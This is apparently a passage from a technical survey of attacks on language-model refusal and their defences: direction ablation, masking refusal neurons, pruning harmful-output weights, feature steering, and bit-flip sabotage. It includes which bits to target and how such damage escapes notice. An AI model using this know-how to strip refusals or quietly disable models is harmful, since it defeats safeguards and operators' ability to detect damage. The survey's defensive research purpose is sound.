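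Spreading refusal over more neurons gives much less protection against an attacker who removes a direction from the model's activations. This attack succeeded on 299 of 313 requests in the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 289 after Distributed Safety Alignment. The extra neurons probably all push the activations in the same direction, so removing it cancels their effects together. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the number of successful attacks fell from 133 to 17, and it isn't clear why. Ying and colleagues did not test Mask2Shield against attacks on directions, and neither study tested an attacker who retrains the model.

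The defence also needs a model that already refuses some requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answered 283 of 313 requests involving unsafe images before any attack. Distributed Safety Alignment reduced this to 182, but the defended model answered 231 after Xie and colleagues removed its refusal neurons. The defence worked far better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another image-reading model, where it cut the number of these requests answered under attack from 169 to 10.

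### Cost to ordinary ability

Distributed Safety Alignment seems to have almost no downside. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 59 to 63 percent on a science test. On a set of requests designed to test for excessive caution, it refused 99.5 percent of the unsafe requests, up from 76.5 percent, while its refusals of safe requests rose only from 4 to 4.8 percent.

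These gains depend on how many neurons the researchers mask. Xie and colleagues tried five numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, and the science score rose only with 8,000. With the other four, it fell to about 55 or 56 percent. Masking 1,000 neurons stopped the main attack completely, but the model then answered only a third of harmless requests. They chose 8,000 because of these results, so the figures for Qwen2.5-7B may be somewhat better than a first attempt on a new model would produce. But masking 8,000 also preserved ability in the other language models they tested.

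Mask2Shield's effect on GSM8K scores varied more. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 74 to 79 percent, Phi-4 slipped from 90 to 88, and Gemma-7B fell from 33 to 26.

The two studies' results differ on how much the masks contribute. When Ying and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack succeeded on 220 requests without a mask, 209 with randomly chosen neurons masked, and 2 with the refusal neurons masked. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Plain training on their examples, or training with only one of their two kinds of disruption, reduced the attack's successes to between 21 and 38 requests, and the full method reduced them to 9.

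Xie and colleagues trained on more harmful requests (2,000 instead of 600) and changed the weights about 20 times as much at each step. Heavier training may spread refusal through the network even without masks. If so, the main benefit of masking would be that it needs less training to do this. Nobody has yet compared the two methods with the same data and settings.

### Disabling harmful output instead of protecting refusal

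An operator could also leave refusal intact and disable the part of the model that produces harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues did this in three open-weight models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

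They removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of each model's weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.001 percent is 80,000 weights, far more than the single weight whose removal disabled Llama-7B.

The researchers then tried several ways of getting harmful answers from the models. They scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or harmless reply) to 1 (full and specific help with the harmful request). The table gives average scores before and after the removal.

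| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in several languages, with role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Long prompts full of harmful examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The last row matters to companies that adapt open-weight models for their own use. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, even when the examples are harmless. Removing the weights before fine-tuning cut the resulting harmfulness by 88 percent in the Llama model, but only 59 percent in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 32 percent in the 32-billion-weight one.

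Under the strongest combination of attacks, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored harmful output in all three models. The method is therefore much more useful when the operator keeps control of the weights than when other people can download and retrain the model.

Orgad and colleagues found that the weights responsible for different kinds of harmful output overlapped substantially, but hardly overlapped with those for answering trivia questions. When they removed weights chosen using only requests for malware, the models also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

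The method did not cleanly separate factual knowledge from harmful output. Removing the weights most responsible for answering trivia questions damaged both roughly in proportion, so the method does not isolate every ability it targets.

#### What the models lost

Most general abilities declined only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent, and its average on reasoning and language tests fell from 63 to 58 percent. Qwen2.5-14B lost about four points on each. Instruction following declined most, partly because the models became too cautious.

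This caution was severe on harmless topics close to those the models had learned to refuse. Llama refused 2 percent of ordinary personal finance questions before the removal and 70 percent after it. The Qwen models still answered about nine in ten of these, but they often apologised first. A company using the altered Llama model for financial advice would notice the refusals immediately, although standard benchmarks might not reveal them.

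With a prompt that kept them from refusing, the models could still say whether a request was harmful and explain why, nearly as well as before. Llama, however, labelled 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent. These results suggest that recognising harmful material and producing it depend on largely different weights. A moderation system needs a model that can do the first without doing the second.

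#### Where the separation comes from

Safety training seems to create much of the separation between harmful output and a model's other abilities. In the safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, Orgad and colleagues could cut harmfulness by 92 percent while losing no more than five points of trivia accuracy. Within the same limit, they could cut it by at most 48 percent in the version without safety training.

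They also followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through successive stages of training. After the model had learned from example answers, removing weights mostly made it refuse more. When the researchers also disabled refusal, removing weights cut harmfulness by only 39 percent, even when they allowed a ten-point loss in trivia accuracy. After the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, the cut was 94 percent. This preference training may explain the larger cut, but the later versions had also had more training overall, and nobody has run a controlled experiment to separate the two explanations.

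The weights that Orgad and colleagues removed are necessary for much of the harmful output but do not produce it on their own. When they kept only those weights, the model collapsed. The weights are also spread widely enough that harmful output has no single point of failure. A narrow group of layers accounted for refusal in each model, but no group of a quarter of the layers accounted for the effect on harmful output, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. To reduce harmful output this way, an operator has to change tens of thousands of weights throughout the network, which is easy with software but would be difficult for someone who can flip only a few bits.

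A switch for harmful answers doesn't control every kind of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found another small set of weights that contributed to this effect. Removing them before fine-tuning reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, although the models still learned the narrow bad advice. Removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally.

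### Using features as switches

An operator could try to control a behaviour without changing weights by using feature steering, which means setting the strength of a feature while the model is running. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder. In a 2024 demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, researchers asked a model for the best way to get to a nearby shop, and it answered that the best way was to walk. When they set a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its normal maximum, the model answered that the best way was to walk across the bridge.

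To be a dependable switch for refusal, a feature would have to make the model refuse when turned up and stop it from refusing when removed. The evidence so far is discouraging on both counts.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found redundant refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some features were inactive during normal refusals and became active only when the researchers suppressed others, so the model often kept refusing. This resembles the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, any one of which was enough to keep that model working. An operator who monitors only the active features may overlook the inactive ones that can replace them.

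The two models differed in how their refusal features were connected. In Llama, suppressing one group of features greatly weakened another, as if they formed a chain. In Gemma, doing the same had little effect, which suggests that Gemma has several separate routes to refusal. A switch that works on one model may therefore fail on another, even if both appear to have the same kind of feature.

Prakash and colleagues also forced the reserve features on while the models answered harmless questions. At moderate strength, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At higher strength it said that meditation was illegal and declined to answer. Llama produced broken sentences in which the word "no" kept appearing, which could be a weak form of refusal or simply damage. The paper gives examples but no overall rates, so it shows that forcing the features on can make Gemma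 refuse, not how often it does.

Many features in Delisle and Tan's tests did not reappear in a retrained autoencoder. The same may happen to refusal features, so an operator might have to look for the off switch again after retraining.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested feature steering more generally by repeating Anthropic's main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with publicly available autoencoders. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. They concluded that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

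Their experiments used one fairly small model, and an AI company with better autoencoders might get more consistent results. But better autoencoders would not fix the way researchers usually name features. A second language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. This describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what the model does when an operator turns the feature up. An operator would have to test the effect of each feature separately, at the strengths and in the situations where they might need the switch.

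## How one flipped bit can break a model

Flipping a bit in a weight gives less control over its value than setting the weight to zero, but it can do more harm by making the weight far larger. The harm depends on which bit flips and on the activation that the weight multiplies.

### Why some bits matter more than others

Computers store a model's weights either as integers or in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has eight bits, b₇ to b₀, and its value is:

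value = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123.

The model multiplies each integer by a scale factor to recover the weight. With a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit changes a weight of 0.05 to −1.23. Developers usually choose the scale so that the largest weight in a group becomes 127 or −127. Flipping the top bit therefore changes any weight in the group by about the size of the largest one.

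Floating point allows much bigger jumps. Each number has a sign bit S, an exponent E and a fraction M:

value = (−1)^S × (1 + M) × 2^(E − bias)

The bias is a constant that depends on the format. In 16-bit floating point (FP16) it is 15, so 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) contrasts this with two milder flips of the same number. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005.

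The table shows how several formats divide their bits, as listed in *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), and what 0.5 becomes when its top exponent bit flips.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 32,768 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 128 |

If a weight in FP32, BF16 or FP16 is between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit turns every exponent bit into a 1. These formats reserve that pattern for infinity and NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. Either value spreads to almost every calculation that uses it. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), researchers flipped bits in the calculations of a small language model during training. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, and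 flips in the top three led to NaN.

Compression can let one flipped bit change many weights. In the microscaling formats that *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) describes, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale factor, so a flip in the scale changes all 32. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) counted how many weights changed in one table of Llama-3-8B after a single flip. One weight changed without compression, and 70 changed with AWQ, a common compression method. In a simulation of a scheme that generates the weights from short stored codes, 16.8 million changed, which is almost the whole table.

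### How a large activation amplifies an error

If a flip changes a weight by Δw, and the weight multiplies an activation x, the output changes by:

Δy = x × Δw

Suppose a flipped bit changes a weight by 0.5. If the activation it multiplies is 6, the output changes by 3, but if the activation is 0.2, the output changes by 0.1. The same flip can therefore do thirty times as much immediate damage in one channel as in another.

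Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced collapses in real models to this effect. They stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, as 8-bit integers and ran 500 trials with random faults. Each trial flipped about 0.03 percent of the bits in the main weight tables, or roughly 200,000 bits. In most trials, perplexity stayed near its normal value of 25. It rose above 100, which they counted as a collapse, in 26 trials, and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

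They then narrowed down which flips were responsible in some of the collapsed trials and repeated those flips one at a time. A single flip could reproduce the collapse. In these trials, the damaged weights all multiplied the same channel, where the activation reached about 6 while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

The 26 collapses do not mean that a random flip has a 5 percent chance of breaking the model, because each trial contained so many flips. If there are k critical bits and any one of them is enough to cause a collapse, then:

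share of trials that collapse = 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k

A share of 5.2 percent gives a k of about 180 out of some 680 million bits. By this rough estimate, a single random flip would break OPT-125M about once in four million tries. The true chance is lower if some of the collapses needed several flips.

Liu and Chen confirmed one such failure in each of three models, caused each time by flipping the top bit of one integer.

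| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Rank of the affected channel by largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.2 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.2 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

Three cases are too few to show that every critical bit works this way, but all three are very unlikely to have landed on such extreme channels by chance.

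### Spreading the large activation over many channels

Liu and Chen's defence, also called Rotated Robustness, spreads a large activation over many channels without changing what the layer computes. It mixes the activations and then mixes the weights in a matching way, so that the two changes cancel. For two channels with activations a and b, the mixing step is:

(a, b) → ((a + b) / √2, (a − b) / √2)

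Suppose the activations are 6 and 0.2 and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The output is 6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 3.06. After mixing, the activations are 4.384 and 4.101, the weights are 0.566 and 0.141, and the output is still 3.06. But an error of 0.5 in one weight could change the output by up to 3 before mixing, and by at most about 2.2 after.

Mathematicians call this kind of mixing a rotation. If X is the table of activations, W the table of weights and Q the rotation, then Q multiplied by its mirror image Qᵀ cancels out, which gives:

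XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Repeating the mixing step spreads the large activation over more channels. Each time the number of channels doubles, its contribution to each one shrinks by a factor of √2, so over d channels it falls from |x| to |x| / √d. An activation of 6 spread over 768 channels contributes about 0.22 to each, and a weight error of 0.5 then changes the output by about 0.11 instead of 3. In practice, the method mixes channels in groups whose size is a power of two, so it splits 768 channels into groups of 512 and 256. An activation of 6 in the larger group contributes about 0.27 to each channel.

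These figures include only the large activation's contribution. Each mixed channel also receives small amounts from the other channels in its group, and these can add up.

Mixing takes computing time, so the method mixes the channels with the largest activations most thoroughly. To test whether this choice mattered, Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned channels at random. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about 181,000 with random assignment and 5.3 with assignment by activation size. This comparison is the study's best evidence that large activations cause the weakness, because the two versions differ only in which channels they mix most.

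#### How well it worked

Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, flipping between about 860,000 and 16 million bits at random in each trial. None of the protected models collapsed.

| Model | Collapses without protection | Worst perplexity without protection | Worst perplexity with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | 12.2 |
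| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 | 8.4 |

In another test, an attacker chose each bit flip to do as much damage as possible to eight models. Without protection, the models collapsed after 2 to 18 flips. With protection, six still worked after 100 flips, and the other two collapsed after 79 and 99.

QuaRot, an existing rotation method, protected the models almost as well. Its developers designed it to make compressed models more accurate, so some compressed models may already have much of this protection by accident. But in the three smallest models, QuaRot failed after 40 to 80 chosen flips, earlier than Rotated Robustness did. It also slowed prompt reading by 14 to 68 percent on the four models that Liu and Chen timed.

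Rotated Robustness slowed prompt processing by 5 to 14 percent and token generation by 0.5 to 10 percent. It increased storage by less than 0.6 percent and required no retraining.

An attacker who knows the rotation can still reproduce the original one-bit failures, but this took flipping 1,906 bits in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. A different attack might need fewer. The defence makes these weak points much less useful to a saboteur who can flip only a few bits, but an operator can still disable the model.

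The protection covers only the integers in the main weight tables, not the scale factors, the table that converts tokens into numbers, the normalisation weights or the stored details of the rotation. Normalisation weights need a separate defence because they multiply each channel by a different amount, so mixing the channels first would change the result. Liu and Chen tested only text models, and models that also process images may have large activations in different channels for different kinds of input.

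### How often a random flip matters

Most random flips do little harm. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in three models with about 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Some flips changed a stored weight, and others changed an activation during a calculation. Averaged over the three models, accuracy never fell by more than about five points.

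Bit flips in weights lower scores by less than two points on multiple-choice questions but by up to five on writing code. A damaged weight affects every token the model writes afterwards, so long answers give it more chances to cause a mistake, whereas a wrong activation directly affects one step of the calculation.

These averages probably combine many harmless flips with a few serious ones. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an activation in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 84 to 63 percent. Flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80 percent.

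The models withstood flips best in integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Half of BF16's bits are exponent bits, compared with a quarter of FP32's, so a random flip in BF16 is more likely to change a value enormously. Huang and colleagues switched one vulnerable part of Phi-3.5-mini from FP16 to integers. This raised the model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 79 to 82 percent when there were faults in its calculations, but lowered it by one percentage point when there were none.

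Errors in activations did the most harm in the last three or four layers, where few layers remained to correct them, though the difference was only one or two points on a science test. The MLP's second multiplication was the most sensitive part of the last layer. These results may not apply to stored weights, whose importance depends on where the large activations are.

A mixture-of-experts model has some natural protection, because a flip in an expert that the router does not select has no effect. Flips in weights lowered scores on two tests by 0.4 to 1.5 points for the mixture-of-experts version of Phi-3.5 and by 0.9 to 2.3 points for the standard version.

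#### Faults in the processor

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that single flips are much more dangerous. The researchers flipped bits in the instructions that a graphics processor carries out while it runs a model. One random flip made 21.7 percent of runs go wrong, averaged over six small models, and eight flips made 85.6 percent go wrong.

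Most of those failures were crashes. Many instructions calculate where in memory to find a number, and a flipped bit in that calculation can send the processor to an address that does not exist. A flip in a stored weight cannot do this, so we can learn little about damaged weights from the crash rate.

The silent errors, in which the model finished but produced different text, are more comparable. Chai and colleagues found them in fewer than 1 percent of runs when they flipped low-order bits, but in up to 24 percent when they flipped the top exponent bit. One such flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sign bit, which is next to the top exponent bit, caused far fewer silent errors.

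They also measured how often an error in one component changed the model's final output. Errors in attention and the MLPs did so only about 3 to 6 percent of the time. The final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token, was the most vulnerable part of every model they tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, errors there changed the output more than 18 percent of the time.

### What a chosen flip can do

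The results are very different when an attacker picks the bit. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on questions about 57 subjects and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In BF16, flipping one chosen bit cut accuracy to zero on both tests in every model. Each test had only 100 examples, and the researchers reported the best of three attempts, but a fall to zero is still strong evidence that one flip can break these models.

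The altered weights stayed within the normal range for their layer, so a check for implausibly large weights would have missed them. This also means the damage came from how the network used those weights, as the amplification formula suggests, rather than from an extreme value such as 10³⁸.

Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 critical bits per model in BF16, depending on the test. They tried only a short list of candidate bits, so the true numbers may be higher. Even 62 is very few in a model with billions of weights, so the same models can withstand almost any random flip.

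Storing weights as integers offered some protection. When the researchers could change only the integer weights of compressed models, one flip was enough to break the model in 11 of 14 cases. But compressed models usually keep a few small parts in floating point, including the normalisation weights. When the researchers could change those too, one flip was enough in all 14 cases. A defence that leaves these parts exposed, as Rotated Robustness does, may therefore still allow a one-bit failure.

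The critical bits clustered in a few layers and components, but protecting only the most vulnerable component would not have been enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded it from their search in Llama-3.1-8B, they still found 18 bits that could each cut accuracy almost to zero if flipped. Flips chosen with the 57-subject test also lowered scores on other tests, cutting Qwen3-8B's score in mathematics from 62 percent to zero and its score on easy science questions from 83 percent to 41 percent.

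Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested how reliably other attacks find such bits. In each of three models, they used five published methods to choose 64 bits per method and flipped the bits one at a time, for 320 tests per model.

| Model | Perplexity rose to 1,000 or more | Accuracy at least halved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69 of 320 | 2 of 320 |
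| Mistral-7B | 58 of 320 | 120 of 320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 320 | 3 of 320 |

Most of the chosen flips had little effect, and in Llama-2-7B one method of choosing bits produced 61 of the 69 very high perplexities. That method found no harmful bits in Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's extreme activations are milder, but they did not test this.

The accuracy figures make Llama-2-7B look more resistant to bit flips than it is. Before any flip, it answered 47 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guessing gives 25 percent, so a flip that reduced the model to guessing would not count as halving its accuracy. The same damage would count for Mistral-7B, which started at 64 percent.

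Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bits in nine models that answer questions about images. Developers had built each one by adding image processing to one of the three language models and training it further. Each of the 64 flips from the most damaging list for Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of all three image models built on it. For the three built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of 64 flips did. As with super weights, weak points in a public model can therefore carry over to products built on it, and an attacker does not need to see those products' weights.

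Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested models that control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. A few chosen flips could cut the rate of completed tasks to zero, while hundreds of random flips were harmless. Models that produced each movement directly or as a series of tokens failed after 1 to 5 chosen flips. Models that used flow matching, which refines a random starting point into a movement over several steps, needed roughly 100 to 300.

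The harmful bits were concentrated in the few layers that generate movements, which makes selective protection practical. In one test, a model that produces movements directly took 3 chosen bit flips to break without protection and 100 with 5.3 percent of its weights protected.

### Whether anyone would notice

A flip that produces infinity or NaN often stops the program or fills the output with errors, so an operator would notice it quickly. Many of the chosen flips are also easy to notice, because a score of zero on a multiple-choice test usually means the answers are no longer in the required form, as happened with the models that lost their critical neurons.

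Wang and colleagues examined how flipping a single bit changed Llama-2-7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. With the most damaging list of bits, 60 of 64 flips made the model answer at least 90 percent of the questions with something other than A, B, C or D. In 53 of the 64 cases, it gave the same output to more than half of the questions, often a blank or a line break. The image models built on Llama-2-7B behaved in much the same way.

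Other flips were harder to spot. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the bits one method chose made a single answer dominate, most often "A", while accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Someone reading a few of these answers would notice nothing strange. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 of the bits the same method chose halved accuracy without making any one answer dominate, so an operator who checked only for repetition would miss serious damage.

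Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token of each answer twice and comparing the two results. This caught 82 percent of the harmful errors in calculations and delayed the first token by only about 3 percent. But it works only for temporary errors. If the flip is in a stored weight, both attempts use the same damaged number and will normally agree. To catch a damaged weight, an operator would have to check the weights directly or regularly test the model on questions with known answers.

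## What width, size and redundancy change

Checking a model for damage helps only after the damage has occurred. Developers could also try to make damage harmless by giving a network more neurons than it needs, but this is not guaranteed to work, because the trained network may still depend mostly on a few of them.

### How many failures a network can tolerate

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved a limit for a network with one layer of neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the task allows an output error of up to ε, and the intact network is already wrong by up to ε′. If w is the largest weight connecting any neuron to the output, the network still does its job after losing any n neurons, as long as:

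n ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

A neuron adds at most w to the output, so losing n of them changes the output by at most n × w. The network tolerates the loss if that change is no larger than the margin, ε − ε′. A network with just enough neurons for its task has no margin, so it cannot tolerate losing any.

Suppose the task allows an error of 0.25 and the intact network's error is at most 0.05, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The table compares three networks whose weights add up to 1.

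| Network | Largest weight | Failures tolerated | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal neurons | 0.1 | 2 | 20% |
| 1,000 equal neurons | 0.001 | 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 neurons, one dominant | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

The third network tolerates no failures because losing its dominant neuron is enough to break it. Width therefore helps only when no neuron contributes much more than the rest. Even then, the wider network can lose a hundred times as many neurons, but that is the same share of its total.

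A developer could in principle remove the weak point by replacing the dominant neuron with 900 copies, each with a weight of 0.001. The output would stay the same, but the network would have 899 more neurons. Nothing in ordinary training particularly favors this arrangement. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also point out that a network with small weights needs more neurons to produce the same output, and that extra neurons affect how much data the network needs to learn well.

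Unlike in this network, activations in large language models can exceed 1, so a neuron with a very large activation can use up the whole margin even if its weight is modest.

They also have many layers. In the worst case, each later layer multiplies an error by:

number of working neurons × largest weight × steepness of the nonlinear function

With 1,000 neurons, a largest weight of 0.001 and a steepness of 1, the worst-case error stays the same size from layer to layer. If the largest weight is 0.01 instead, the error grows tenfold per layer, or 10,000-fold over four layers. Widening a deep network can therefore increase the worst-case error unless the weights shrink in proportion. Errors in real networks usually grow much less than this because they partly cancel.

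### A fixed number of faults or a fixed rate

Studies of size and robustness seem to contradict each other, partly because some give every model the same number of faults and others give every weight or bit the same chance of failing. For example, if exactly three neurons fail in each of the two equal networks above, the ten-neuron network breaks but the thousand-neuron network hardly changes.

If each neuron instead has a 10 percent chance of failing, the ten-neuron network loses more than two neurons, and so breaks, about 7 percent of the time. The wider network loses 100 neurons on average and breaks only if it loses more than 200, which almost never happens. At a 30 percent chance, the small network survives 38 percent of the time, while the wide one almost always breaks. Width makes the result of random faults more predictable, which helps when the fault rate is below what the network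 can tolerate and hurts when it is above.

A deliberate attack is closer to a fixed number of faults, since an attacker who can flip only five bits is limited to five whether the model is large or small. Hardware faults increase roughly in proportion to model size, because a model with ten times as many weights fills ten times as much memory and collects about ten times as many faults.

#### The same number of flips in large and small models

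Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 4.8 percent in the smallest model and 58.4 percent in the largest. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy in larger models.

But 5,000 flips are about 47 times denser in the smaller model. The table adds the density to the results they report.

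| Model size | Bits flipped | Flips per million weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 5,000 | 0.07 | 58.4% |
| 7 billion | 500 | 0.07 | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 0.7 | 15.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 3.3 | 4.8% |

The first two rows have the same density, and the gap between the models is much smaller there. The larger model still did better, but larger models usually start with higher scores, so some of that gap may have existed before any bit flipped.

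Yan and colleagues do not make clear whether they chose these flips or made them at random. The damage looks too severe for random flips in ordinary weights, since Liu and Chen's Llama-2-7B almost always survived far more of them. The flips in these tests may have hit unusually sensitive bits, or the compressed file format may have made each flip more harmful.

Even if size helps against a fixed number of random flips, it may not help against chosen ones. Qin and colleagues disabled a model with 72 billion weights by removing only three neurons. An attacker targets the largest contribution, and adding ordinary neurons does not make that contribution smaller.

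#### The same fault rate in wide and narrow networks

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of size in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. When every stored bit had a 1 in 100,000 chance of flipping, a network with 1,024 neurons in its hidden layer lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy, while one with 64 largely kept its accuracy.

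The wider network had far more bits to flip. The images have 784 pixels, so if every pixel feeds every neuron, the wide network has about 814,000 weights and the narrow one about 51,000. With 32 bits per weight, that means roughly 260 flips in the wide network and 16 in the narrow one. About eight of the 260 would hit a top exponent bit, which can make a small weight enormous. The narrow network would average one such flip every two trials.

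Bacellar and colleagues give a different explanation. Flips tend to push weights in one direction on average, and this systematic error builds up as a neuron receives more inputs. But their own formulas suggest that the effect is tiny at this fault rate. For n inputs and a fault rate of p:

systematic squared error / random squared error ≤ about n × p

With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, so the systematic part is at most about 1 percent of the error. The larger number of flips is a more likely cause. The experiment does not show which network would do better if both received the same number of flips.

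Deeper networks also did worse at a fixed rate. In the simplified model that Bacellar and colleagues use, every layer adds a new squared error v and multiplies the error it receives by g:

squared error after L layers = v × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

Suppose each layer adds an error of size v and multiplies the error it receives by g. The total error never exceeds 2v if g is 0.5, but it reaches 63v after six layers if g is 2. The danger of extra depth therefore depends on whether the layers shrink or enlarge errors.

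Bacellar and colleagues compared networks that took up the same amount of storage and found that those with at least 90 percent of their connections removed withstood more flips than fully connected ones. A damaged weight does no harm when its input is zero or when the connection does not exist.

Networks that use small lookup tables instead of weights tolerated flipped bits much better than standard floating-point networks. In a table with six yes-or-no inputs, one flipped bit changes the answer for only one of the 64 possible input patterns. The lookup-table networks lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when 10 percent of their bits flipped, while the floating-point networks did no better than chance when only 1 percent flipped. Researchers have yet to show that lookup tables can replace a whole transformer.

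#### Mixed results in small language models

Chai and colleagues injected the same number of processor faults into a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The larger model in each family failed less often overall, but most of the failures were crashes.

The more detailed results differ by model family. In GPT-2 and Qwen3, an error in one component was about 45 percent less likely to change the larger model's output than the smaller one's. In Llama 3.2, it was about 15 percent more likely. Across six tasks and three families, the larger model was more reliable in 7 comparisons and less reliable in 11.

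The most sensitive layer also tended to be more vulnerable in larger models. In Llama 3.2, the most sensitive layer had an error rate of nearly 30 percent in the 3-billion-weight model and less than 10 percent in the 1-billion-weight model. Most of the larger model's other layers were fairly robust. Increasing a model's size may therefore add redundancy in most layers while making one layer more critical. But the study tested only two sizes per family, with very few examples for each task, so it cannot establish a trend.

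### What a damaged model loses first

Size has little effect on the order in which a model's abilities fail. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as zeroing random weights or neurons, and three were standard compression methods. They found that a simple formula described most of the decline:

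share of ability left = e^(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. At h = 0.5, a task with n = 1 keeps 61 percent of its score above guessing, and a task with n = 3 keeps 22 percent.

Different kinds of random damage made tasks fail in nearly the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). The order in Qwen2.5-32B was also close to that in smaller Qwen2.5 models.

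The best predictor of a task's fragility was the margin by which the intact model scored the right answer above the best wrong one. This is much like the margin in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's limit, since the model still gives the right answer as long as the disturbance is smaller than the margin. Fragility was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so a task with twice the margin was about a quarter as fragile.

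Models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones, and lost the ability to write an answer before the ability to pick it from a list. Someone who disabled a model gradually by adding random damage would therefore remove obscure knowledge and exact formatting first, and facts like the capitals of well-known countries among the last.

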